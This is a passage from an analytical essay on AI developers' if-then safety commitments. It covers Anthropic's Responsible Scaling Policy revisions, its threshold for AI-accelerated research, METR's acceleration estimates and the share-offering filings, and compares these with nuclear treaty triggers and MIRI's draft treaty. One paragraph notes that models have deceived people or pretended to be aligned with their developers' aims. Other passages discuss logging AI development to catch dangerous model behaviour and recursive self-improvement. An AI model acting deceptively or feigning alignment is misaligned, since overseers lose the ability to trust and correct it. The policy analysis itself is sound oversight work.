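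However, Williams and Freund had never thought it likely that Anthropic would pause. The earlier promise also had an escape clause in a footnote. In 2023 the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 it let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor reached, or was about to reach, one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund conclude that admitting such limits is better than keeping a promise the company would not honour.

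That is a fair point about honesty, but it doesn't fully excuse the earlier promise. Williams and Freund also note that many people took the commitment to pause as binding, and that Anthropic did not correct them. People who had relied on it learned that it wasn't binding only when the company withdrew it. The change also gave up a stronger default. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to invoke the escape clause and explain why, whereas now it starts from weaker safeguards and needs a reason to strengthen them.

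### The incentive not to declare

A developer that judges whether its own model has reached a trigger has an incentive to say it has not, and the incentive grows with the cost of the required response. Williams and Freund mention this as one of the justifications for rewriting Anthropic's policy. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had met a higher threshold would have required very expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it, which could have misled the public about the risk.

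The earlier formula for when to prepare shows how strong this incentive can be. For society, a response that costs c and prevents a loss of h is worthwhile once the chance of danger, p, exceeds c/h. A company bears only part of the loss, say a share s, through lawsuits, lost customers and damage to its reputation. On cost alone, it would act only when

p > c / (s × h).

In the earlier example of a $50 million precaution against a $1 billion loss, a company that bears a quarter of the loss would wait until the chance of the loss was 20% instead of 5%. If the response is a pause that costs $300 million, pausing is worthwhile for society once the chance reaches 30%. The company would lose money by declaring the threshold met even if the loss were certain, because its share of the loss is only $250 million.

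Companies consider more than cost, and the people who work on safety policies often care deeply about the risk. But when a threshold is worded vaguely, such as whether a model can "significantly help" a beginner, the evidence may allow several readings, and a company under pressure can sincerely prefer the one that lets it continue.

Anthropic's record fits this account. It applied ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 without having established that the model needed them, and later said they had come at a reasonable cost to the business. The safeguards for higher levels might have been unattainable, and the company removed the obligation to apply them before any model reached those levels. But these are only a few decisions, and they would also fit Anthropic's own explanation.

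Karnofsky reserved if-then commitments for dangers whose safeguards are difficult, since companies should adopt easy ones immediately. The commitments therefore apply where developers have the strongest reason to avoid declaring that a model has reached a threshold, which makes this incentive hard to remove. It could help to penalize developers for wrongly denying that a threshold has been reached, have an outsider decide, or make the consequences less burdensome. Anthropic mostly chose the last option. That should make its statements about risk more candid, but less depends on them.

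### When thresholds move

Critics had accused Anthropic of weakening its promises well before 2026. Readers of *anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discussed the release of Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. One was confused about the difference between a model that had reached ASL-3 and one that Anthropic was treating as if it had, and reasonably asked whether this meant that the company had technically not broken its promise. Outsiders could not answer that question from the policy.

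The more serious criticism is that companies move thresholds when they become inconvenient. The changelog shows some changes at convenient times, such as the narrowing of the security standard in May 2025, but it also shows additions, including a threshold for AI research in 2024 and another for weapons in 2025. Some later wording is also more precise. Since May 2026, the threshold for novel weapons has described the team a model would be helping, which has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, and the scarce expertise the model would replace, which perhaps a few hundred specialists in the world have.

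A company should change its thresholds when it learns more about a risk, but it might also change them to avoid triggering them. A delay between announcing a change and benefiting from it would distinguish the two motives. Anthropic requires its board to approve revisions and publishes each new version on or before the date it takes effect, so the public may learn of a new threshold on the day it begins to apply. If revisions covered only models that a company had not yet started to train, the company could still correct mistakes but could not exempt a model it had already built.

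#### Retroactive commitments

Another proposal is that companies keep "retroactive" if-then commitments, meaning promises that a careful person would have made several years ago. In 2020, for example, someone might have promised to pause AI development if models appeared to deceive people or pretended to be aligned with their developers' aims. Models have since done such things, or come close. Under this proposal, companies should therefore pause until safety researchers agree on safeguards and the companies have put them in place. On this view, a system that looks potentially dangerous is reason enough to stop, even if it has not strictly met the condition.

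This is a useful protest against getting used to things that would once have caused alarm, but it works badly as a trigger. Nobody made the promise in 2020, so no developer could plan for it. People who write it now know which events took place, so they can choose those and forget the alarming predictions that did not come true. A person in 2020 could also have been wrong about what was dangerous, as Anthropic came to believe it had been about its threshold for autonomous replication. A pause "until researchers agree" might also never end.

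A more modest version would use promises that companies actually made. Each time a developer releases a model, it could publish what its earlier policies would have required. If every version would have required the same thing, the revisions made no difference to that model. If the 2023 policy would have required a delay and the current one does not, the company would have to explain which judgement had changed. The old policies are public, so nobody would have to guess what a careful person might have written.

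### The pause of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, CNN). The announcement, in an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, covered several measures that are easy to confuse.

The release pause was to last until Anthropic had improved its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that the company believed more capable models require. Anthropic had also limited its employees' use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. Separately, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that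 the company had delayed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks to improve alignment and protect the weights against theft. It could extend that delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

No public account identifies a trigger declared in advance for any of these decisions. Nolan reports that Amodei described the training delay as proactive and said no safety or security incident had prompted it. Neither Johnson nor Nolan mentions a capability threshold or either of the situations in which the Responsible Scaling Policy still requires a delay. Under the policy, Anthropic may also pause in other circumstances, and would strongly consider doing so to make its models safer.

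The release pause nevertheless resembles the last part of Karnofsky's scheme, since the company waited because the safeguard was not ready. But there was no condition that outsiders could have watched for. A customer could not have predicted the pause from the published policy, and a critic will not be able to tell in January whether Anthropic ought to be satisfied. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also makes a much larger conditional promise. He believes that AI can be built safely and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", so the trigger is a change in the company's own opinion.

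The episode counts against the fear that Anthropic would never hold back a model after dropping its general promise to pause. It is weaker evidence about what the company would do if it had more to lose, because its shares rose by about 7% after the announcement and the training delay may have had little effect on its progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's research continues during it, though he suspects the true figure is slightly higher. His group, the AI Futures Project, forecasts AI development and wants a much longer slowdown.

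Anthropic also said that it would try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Lifland expects this to matter more if the company keeps doing so through a period of very rapid progress, when it could delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. A waiting period is a much clearer promise than a threshold because it starts on a date that can be checked in the company's records. It is still unclear which models are advanced enough to count.

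Amodei now wants the law to block the training or release of models that lack matching safeguards, which the voluntary policy no longer promises to do. He is also open to limits on the computing power that companies use for AI research, but Johnson reports that he is more enthusiastic about blocking models, because this rewards companies for developing safeguards. Lifland prefers the limits on computing power. He supports giving the government power to block models, but expects disputes about risk that current science cannot settle.

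## Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research, 2024 to 2026

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it had met its capability threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. It added this threshold to its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024 and had since reworded it four times. The threshold affects all the other thresholds, because faster research shortens the warning they give. If the pace of progress doubles, a developer that needs nine months to secure its servers has to start when the dangerous model would still be 18 months away at the old pace.

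### From a junior researcher to a rate of progress

In March 2025 Anthropic split the threshold into two, one for models that could automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company and the other for a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress.

An evaluator can test for the entry-level ability before release by giving a model the tasks a junior researcher would get. But few tests cover whether the model can also ask for help, notice when an experiment has gone wrong and learn the job over months, as a junior researcher does. Anthropic's research tests were saturated by February 2026. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees when it judged the risk from automated research to be very low.

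In its original review, METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and people tend to answer such surveys unreliably. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. Even if all 16 respondents had agreed, 17% of all staff could still have disagreed, by the arithmetic given earlier for failed tries. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons, including its own tests of the model. It recommended that Anthropic report more leading indicators, which are measurements that change early. It also noted that AI could speed up research substantially long before automating it fully.

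The February 2026 version of the policy defined dramatic acceleration as two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, in a single year. Using a fixed period prevents anyone from moving the baseline later. But developers have no agreed measure of how much AI improved in those years, and the pace could double just because companies bought far more chips. Anthropic conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", or turn into something it could measure. It revised the definition in April and again in July.

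### The July 2026 definition

Anthropic now counts the threshold as met in either of two cases. One is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic no longer lists replacing an entry-level researcher as a threshold, so this test now covers the whole research staff instead of one junior job. Replacing the whole staff would be easier to recognise but would come much later.

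The threshold would also be met if Anthropic were to "observe or expect" double the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities, and AI were a plausible cause of much of the acceleration.

Double the rate means as much progress in one year as the baseline would bring in two. In Anthropic's example, training compute grows threefold in a normal year and better algorithms make each operation three times as effective, so effective compute grows 3 × 3 = 9-fold. Two such years would multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81, and a year of doubled progress therefore needs growth of about 81-fold. In general, if effective compute normally grows by a factor of G each year, progress at r times the normal rate means growth of

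Gʳ.

Growth of 18-fold, which sounds like double, is only about 1.3 times the normal rate.

The rate of progress must be at least double each of two baselines. One is the rate Anthropic would expect if AI were not contributing significantly to research. The other is the fastest rate it has seen without such contributions, over at least three generations of models. This second baseline prevents a recovery from a slow period from counting as a doubling. For example, a company that normally makes one unit of progress a year but once averaged 1.3 units a year across three generations would have to reach 2.6 units a year.

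Anthropic also excludes growth that comes from other causes, such as more staff or more compute. If a company used 27 times as much compute and its algorithms improved by the usual threefold, effective compute would grow 81-fold without meeting the threshold. But Anthropic only has to find it "plausible" that automation explains a substantial part of the doubling, so the threshold can be met even if the cause is in doubt. The trend must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

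### Why faster researchers are not enough

Anthropic warns in the policy that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double progress. In its example, if compute keeps growing threefold a year, an 81-fold overall gain in one year requires algorithms to improve 27-fold, which would take three years at their normal threefold rate.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, extends this reasoning to estimate the labour needed for a two- to threefold speed-up. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so Cotra uses a simple economic model in which labour and compute for experiments matter equally. If compute stays the same, algorithmic progress rises only with the square root of labour, so the speed-up takes four to nine times as much labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and Cotra guesses that keeping up a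 doubled pace for several months may take about ten times as much labour.

The same model shows how little a modest gain in productivity achieves. Suppose AI multiplies researchers' labour by u, and compute and algorithms contribute equally to progress, as in Anthropic's example. Overall progress then speeds up by a factor of

(1 + √u) / 2.

Doubling productivity makes progress only 1.2 times as fast, and it takes a ninefold gain to double it.

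The amount of code engineers produce is a leading indicator of progress, but a poor proxy for it. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged, and that a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025. But if writing code had taken half of an engineer's time and nothing else became faster, even instant coding would only double the amount of finished work. In an online discussion of a post by Kwa on Anthropic's figures, one participant described testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often.

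### Just under two

In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic judged itself against the July definition. It wrote in the public version that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The evidence included models that outsiders could not test. One of them appeared more powerful than anything the company had released, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

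METR also read the private version of the report, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2". METR calculated from the private report's figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

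In Anthropic's ninefold example, 1.97 times the normal rate means 76-fold growth in a year, compared with 81-fold at the threshold. No current measure of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish the two. The wording "not yet by a factor of 2" was consistent with the estimate, but it gave readers little idea of how close Anthropic was to the threshold.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes, however, that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it by then.

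### METR's measurement

On 5 November, METR published that review together with a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had invited METR to examine its internal data and interview its staff. METR accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free access to models, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks on the assessment, held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use. They did not ask to try the unreleased models.

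Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The interval accounts only for uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions, such as different distributions of difficulty among the tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

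The result also depends on which models METR includes. With models from all developers, it fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations: Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's newest unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Using only the public models, a reader could argue that Anthropic had made a single jump with its Mythos models and otherwise kept to its old pace.

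The table converts these estimates into yearly growth, using Anthropic's ninefold baseline. The conversion is only illustrative, because the index does not measure effective compute directly.

| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier rate | Growth in a year, if the normal year is 9-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Low figure that would not have surprised METR | 1.3 | 17-fold |
| Index, with models from all developers | 1.4 | 22-fold |
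| Index, with Anthropic's models only | 1.9 | 65-fold |
| METR's calculation from the private August report | 1.97 | 76-fold |
| Anthropic's threshold | 2 | 81-fold |
| High figure that would not have surprised METR | 3 | 729-fold |

METR's evidence on what caused the acceleration fits the policy's other conditions fairly well. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, although other factors had probably played a larger role in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

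In informal polls that October, Anthropic's staff said its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Under the earlier formula, a 12-fold gain would make overall progress about 2.2 times as fast, close to METR's estimate. But METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and the formula leaves out Cotra's point that ideas get harder to find.

#### The same figures, different rulings

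Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, read the public version of the report and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. That is a natural reading if March 2024 to October 2025 is the right baseline. But the policy requires a comparison with the fastest extended progress, and Brinsa notes that Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for part of the time before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it was. If Anthropic's best three generations improved 10% faster than METR's baseline, the index result falls from 1.9 to 1.7.

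The other baseline is harder to apply because it requires estimating how fast Anthropic would be progressing today without AI's help. Suppose progress is running at 1.9 times the old rate and AI is responsible for 80% of the extra 0.9. Without AI, progress would be running at about 1.18 times the old rate, so AI has made it only about 1.6 times as fast. If AI's share of the increase stayed at 80%, progress would have to reach about 2.7 times the old rate before AI had doubled it.

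Two judges could therefore accept all of METR's figures and still disagree about whether Anthropic had met its threshold, because one might compare today's progress with the old rate and the other with an estimate of today's rate without AI. The July wording is more detailed than the wording it replaced, but the added detail includes a quantity that nobody can observe.

### The share-offering filings

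While METR was finishing its work, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that one of the risks Anthropic described was that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. Anthropic amended the filing twice in the next 15 days, and in between it published a system card, or safety report, for a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2.

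| Date | Document | Whether Anthropic had met the threshold | Whether it would notice an acceleration in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Original filing | No warning that it was about to | It might not |
| 2 November | First amendment | It "may imminently meet" the definition | It had already failed to in the past |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 system card | The model had not, "though this assessment is uncertain" | Anthropic planned to publish more on acceleration |
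| 10 November | Second amendment | Yes | It had already failed to in the past |

Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the amendment of 2 November cited internal estimates as well as expectations for future models. Eight days later, Anthropic based its determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and explicitly not on what it had observed from current models. It also removed a sentence denying that it had designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

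Zinner explains that the system card and the second amendment, which are a day apart, can both be true despite seeming to contradict each other, because the system card concerns one model and the amendment concerns the company's overall pace. Anthropic also wrote in the system card that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to being able to replace its research staff. METR (2026) had similarly judged in June that an earlier model, Mythos 5, probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks.

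Anthropic has declared the threshold met because of future models and its overall pace of progress, while judging that its newest released model does not meet it. The policy requires an outside review of any risk report that covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out important information, and it defines a model as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it "crosses the threshold". On a literal reading, the declaration does not yet make any existing model highly capable, so it might not trigger the mandatory review. Anthropic's promises to delay, which depend on competitors, are broader because they also cover a highly capable model that Anthropic "will imminently develop".

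The policy also contains plans for when the threshold is met. Anthropic intends to run ambitious security research projects, keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for dangerous behaviour by people or models. It also plans to have an outside expert review its progress reports. Declaring the threshold met does not start a deadline for any of these plans. In the second amendment, Anthropic wrote only that it was "evaluating the implications" and that more reports would follow.

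thezvi, the name under which Mowshowitz blogs, had predicted in August that AI companies would modify a threshold if they crossed it in a way that seemed harmless. Anthropic did declare this one met, which counts against the simplest version of that prediction. But it did so in a document for investors, and two days later Zinner could find no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page. A company can face lawsuits if it leaves an important risk out of a prospectus. That may have been a stronger reason to disclose than anything in the voluntary policy.

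### What "expect" gained and lost

Benchmark trends lag behind research speed, because the research behind a new model is already finished by the time its scores show faster progress. Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that much of its evidence has this lag. A doubling defined over a year also takes up to a year to establish. If the faster pace began in October 2025, nobody could have observed a full year of it until October 2026. By then Anthropic would have made as much progress as it would have made in two years at the old pace. If it then began a nine-month security project, it would make another 18 months' worth of progress before finishing the project.

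The word "expect" lets Anthropic act on forecasts instead of waiting for that record. It can measure a partly trained model or estimate how much the next model will speed up its researchers. It can therefore rule at T − L, before the doubling has occurred, which makes the threshold easier to use beforehand.

Anthropic used little of that extra time. The word was in its policy by July, and METR considers it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold that month. The definition allowed an early ruling but didn't require one, and Anthropic declared the threshold met almost four months later, after METR had already measured a roughly twofold acceleration.

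It also leaves open how confident Anthropic must be and how far ahead it should look. A company might say it expects a doubling if it sees a 60% chance of one within three years, or if it is 95% sure of one next quarter. Many AI researchers might have considered the threshold met years ago under the first reading, while the ruling might come only a few weeks before the evidence under the second. Anthropic hasn't disclosed which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

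Later events cannot fully settle the question either. If progress is only 1.5 times as fast in 2027, Anthropic may still have sincerely expected a doubling in November 2026. An independent judge would need the company's internal forecasts to examine what it believed and why. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material that Anthropic's redactions kept it from sharing. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check.

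An observed doubling was hard to verify, given that METR's estimates ran from 1.1 to 2.9, but outsiders can at least repeat part of that analysis with public models and dispute the method. For the forecasts, they have only Anthropic's conclusion. This matters less while Anthropic is declaring the threshold met, since a company has little reason to invent a finding that brings it more scrutiny. It would matter more if a developer could avoid expensive duties by announcing that it did not expect a doubling, because outsiders could not show that its own forecasts contradicted the announcement.

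A more precise clause could restore some of the lost clarity and still give early warning. For example, Anthropic could treat the threshold as met when it estimates a more than 50% chance of a doubling over the next 12 months. It could give its forecasts to an outside evaluator before training each model and publish them once they were no longer commercially sensitive. Judges could then check whether the company had acted on its forecasts and, over several models, whether those forecasts tended to be too low. This depends on measurements that remain good enough to score the forecasts, which is doubtful given the difficulties that Kinniment and colleagues reported.

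## Triggers in treaties

Arms control treaties have used numerical triggers for decades, so they show what happens after governments agree on a number. Whether a trigger has been met is harder to settle under a treaty than under most domestic law, because a state usually has to judge a rival from outside, without a regulator's power to demand records, and no court can make the rival accept the result.

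### The 150-kiloton limit

In July 1974 President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. It barred both countries from testing nuclear weapons underground at yields above 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Ifft, who was deputy to the chief American delegate, recalls in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that the State Department wanted a lower limit and the Defense Department a higher one, and that the two leaders chose the figure. Another delegate says in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007) that he had expected them to settle on something like 100, 200 or 300 kilotons.

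The 150-kiloton limit was a real constraint, even though nothing in particular happens to a bomb at that yield. Between 1972 and 1976, the Soviet Union carried out at least 24 tests with reported yields above the limit, and the United States carried out at least 13.

A government could tell beforehand whether a planned test would comply, because its own designers chose the yield, though they could not choose it exactly. The two sides so agreed that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would be a reason for consultation and would not count as violations. In the 1976 *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, Scowcroft instructed the American negotiator not to say how large a slight breach could be. He also confirmed that the United States would test weapons designed to yield up to the full 150 kilotons, which made some breaches likely.

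The negotiators classified nuclear explosions by location rather than intent. The Soviet Union used nuclear explosions for civil engineering, such as putting out oil-well fires, and no inspector could have shown that these taught its scientists nothing about weapons. The two governments therefore agreed to count any explosion at a declared test site as a weapons test. Explosions anywhere else came under a companion treaty, which also limited each blast to 150 kilotons.

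#### From a tremor to a yield

American scientists could not visit the Soviet test sites, so they estimated yields from seismic waves recorded thousands of kilometres away. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a report to the US Congress, explains the method. Seismologists measure the height of the wave (A) and the duration of one cycle (T), and add a correction for distance (d) to get the magnitude:

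m = log₁₀(A/T) + d.

They then work out the yield in kilotons, Y, from

m = a + b log₁₀ Y + c,

where a and b come from explosions of known yield and c allows for the geology of the site. Most of the known yields came from American tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the wave. The main Soviet test site, in eastern Kazakhstan, lies on cold, solid rock that transmits it well. The same bomb therefore produced a larger signal there.

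The difference was about 0.3 to 0.4 units of magnitude. Leaving out a correction of c inflates the estimated yield by a factor of 10^(c/b). If b is 0.8, a missing correction of 0.35 makes a legal test of 150 kilotons look like one of about 410. With the same b, using 0.3 instead of 0.4 raises every estimated Soviet yield by about a third.

The measurements also contained random error. American officials often described their estimates as accurate to a factor of two, so for a reading of 150 kilotons there was a 95% chance that the true yield lay between 75 and 300. Seismologists can reduce this by combining independent methods. If each of n methods is accurate to a factor of F, together they are accurate to a factor of

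F^(1/√n),

so three methods with a factor of two give about 1.5. With one such method, an analyst could be 95% confident that a single test had broken the limit only if it read above about 270 kilotons. Averaging over many tests reduces the random error too, but it does nothing about a mistake in c, which pushes every estimate in the same direction.

#### A "likely violation"

In March 1987 the Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. Some had produced much larger signals than 150-kiloton American tests, and the largest Soviet explosions in Kazakhstan had become markedly larger about two years after the signing.

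The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* questioned the geological correction that the Carter administration began to apply in 1977. The correction made tests that had appeared to be around 300 kilotons legal on paper. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, instead blamed the charges of cheating on a failure to allow properly for the differences between the two test sites.

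Later evidence mostly supports Evernden and Marsh. The Office of Technology Assessment published estimates for the six largest explosions in eastern Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986. The estimates averaged 153 kilotons using one type of seismic wave, and 150 when seismologists added a second type where possible. About ten of more than 200 Soviet tests seemed to exceed the 150-kiloton limit, depending on the method, but so did about as many American tests when analyzed the same way. If a country tests at exactly 150 kilotons, about half of its tests will have estimates above the limit. The Soviet Union may also have moved its larger tests to Kazakhstan from an Arctic site, which would explain the jump in yields without a violation.

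Ratification would have required each side to give the other geological data and the yields of two explosions in each distinct part of its test site. This would have improved the estimate of c, although the Americans would have had to take the Soviet figures on trust. The US Senate withheld its consent, partly because nobody could measure Soviet yields well enough, so the exchange did not take effect.

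How much proof people wanted also depended on what they thought of the treaty. An unresolved accusation was useful to opponents of test bans because it was a reason not to ratify. The US government also kept the constants in its yield formula secret, so outsiders could not fully check its calculations.

#### The joint experiment and the 1990 protocol

The two governments ended the deadlock by measuring each other's explosions. Soviet scientists measured one in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and American scientists measured one in Kazakhstan on 14 September. The American method, called CORRTEX, uses a cable in a hole drilled beside the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and scientists calculate the yield from the wave's speed. Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, calculated a yield of 113 kilotons for the Kazakh test from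 its seismic waves alone.

Once scientists know the yield of one explosion at a site, they can correct their estimates for other explosions there, including past ones. The Office of Technology Assessment expected calibrated seismic readings to be accurate to a factor of 1.3, as good as CORRTEX. At that accuracy, a reading of about 190 kilotons, rather than 270, would be enough to show a breach with 95% confidence. The Soviet offer to allow calibration was also some evidence that the country had complied, since a government that had been cheating would have been unlikely to help its rival recalculate its past yields.

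Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed a new protocol in June 1990, and the treaty finally entered into force that December. Each side could take on-site measurements of the other's tests above 50 kilotons and send inspectors to those above 35. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty* (1990) explains why setting these levels far below the limit helps. To hide a 300-kiloton test, the Soviet Union would have had to muffle it to about 35 kilotons instead of about 150. That would have taken an enormous underground cavity, years of work and hundreds of millions of dollars.

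The committee ruled out any major past Soviet violation, but it could not tell whether the Soviet Union had complied fully or had broken the limit slightly a few times. Ifft writes that this is still unknown, and that the United States may also have accidentally exceeded the limit. Under the new system, Soviet monitors measured only two American tests before US testing stopped in 1992, and American monitors measured no Soviet tests, because the Soviet Union had already stopped testing.

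Both countries also kept developing new types of warheads under the limit, though it stopped them from testing very large ones. The committee noted that tests below 150 kilotons could meet most needs.

Compliance can be disputed even when the limit is zero and nobody has to estimate how large an explosion was. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Questions Russian CTBT Compliance* reports that in 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency questioned whether Russia was complying with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions. The association replied in *U.S. Claims of Illegal Russian Nuclear Testing* that governments agree on what the treaty prohibits, and that the treaty provides for short-notice inspections, but only after it enters into force.

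### A quantity tied to lead time

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear material to check that states are not diverting it to weapons. It plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount that might be enough to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. For plutonium this is 8 kilograms. For highly enriched uranium it is the amount that contains 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

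The agency pairs this quantity with a "conversion time", the time a state would need to turn diverted material into the metal parts of a bomb. It estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium that is already metal, one to three weeks for pure plutonium oxide, and one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel. It uses these times to set goals for how quickly inspectors should detect a diversion. The goals are one month for fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the agency bases the frequency of its inspections on these goals.

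This is the clearest example in any treaty system of a trigger built around lead time, though the lead time is sometimes too short. For plutonium metal, the one-month goal is longer than the conversion time, so a state could finish the bomb's parts about three weeks before inspectors noticed, even if they met their goal. The inspectors would have slightly longer than the conversion time suggests, because it doesn't include transporting the material or assembling the bomb.

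The 8-kilogram figure is debatable, since the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kilograms of plutonium. But a state gains little by disputing it, because the figure determines how closely inspectors look, not what conduct is legal. A state that secretly takes 5 kilograms from a declared store to make a weapon has still broken its promise.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which underlies most of these inspections, uses a date to decide who counts as a nuclear-weapon state. A country qualifies only if it had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, and five had done so: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. The treaty opened for signature in 1968, so every country knew which states qualified before it signed. Countries that tested after the cutoff cannot gain the status, so India remained outside the category after exploding a device in 1974, as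 did Pakistan and North Korea after their later tests. The definition is almost perfectly clear, but it becomes a less accurate guide to which countries have nuclear weapons as more countries acquire them.

### MIRI's draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that superintelligent AI would probably cause human extinction, has published a full draft treaty to prevent anyone from building it. The draft, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, sets these limits:

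- Nobody may carry out a training run above 10²⁴ operations.
- Nobody may use more than 10²³ operations to train an existing model further.
- A run above 10²² operations needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who first see the code, the data and an estimate of the total.
- Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s must be in a declared facility that the parties can monitor.

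The draft settles some of the counting questions that domestic laws leave open. For example, a developer has to report either the operations it performed or their equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher. Like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the draft uses a cutoff date. Models from before the agreement remain legal, including the 50 to 100 that had exceeded 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025, but all later training of them falls under the lower limit.

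#### Why those numbers

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* concedes that nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence. The institute would prefer to limit models' capabilities, but developers learn what those are only after training, when it might be too late. It compares the situation to driving towards a cliff in fog, not knowing how far away it is, when the sensible response is to brake.

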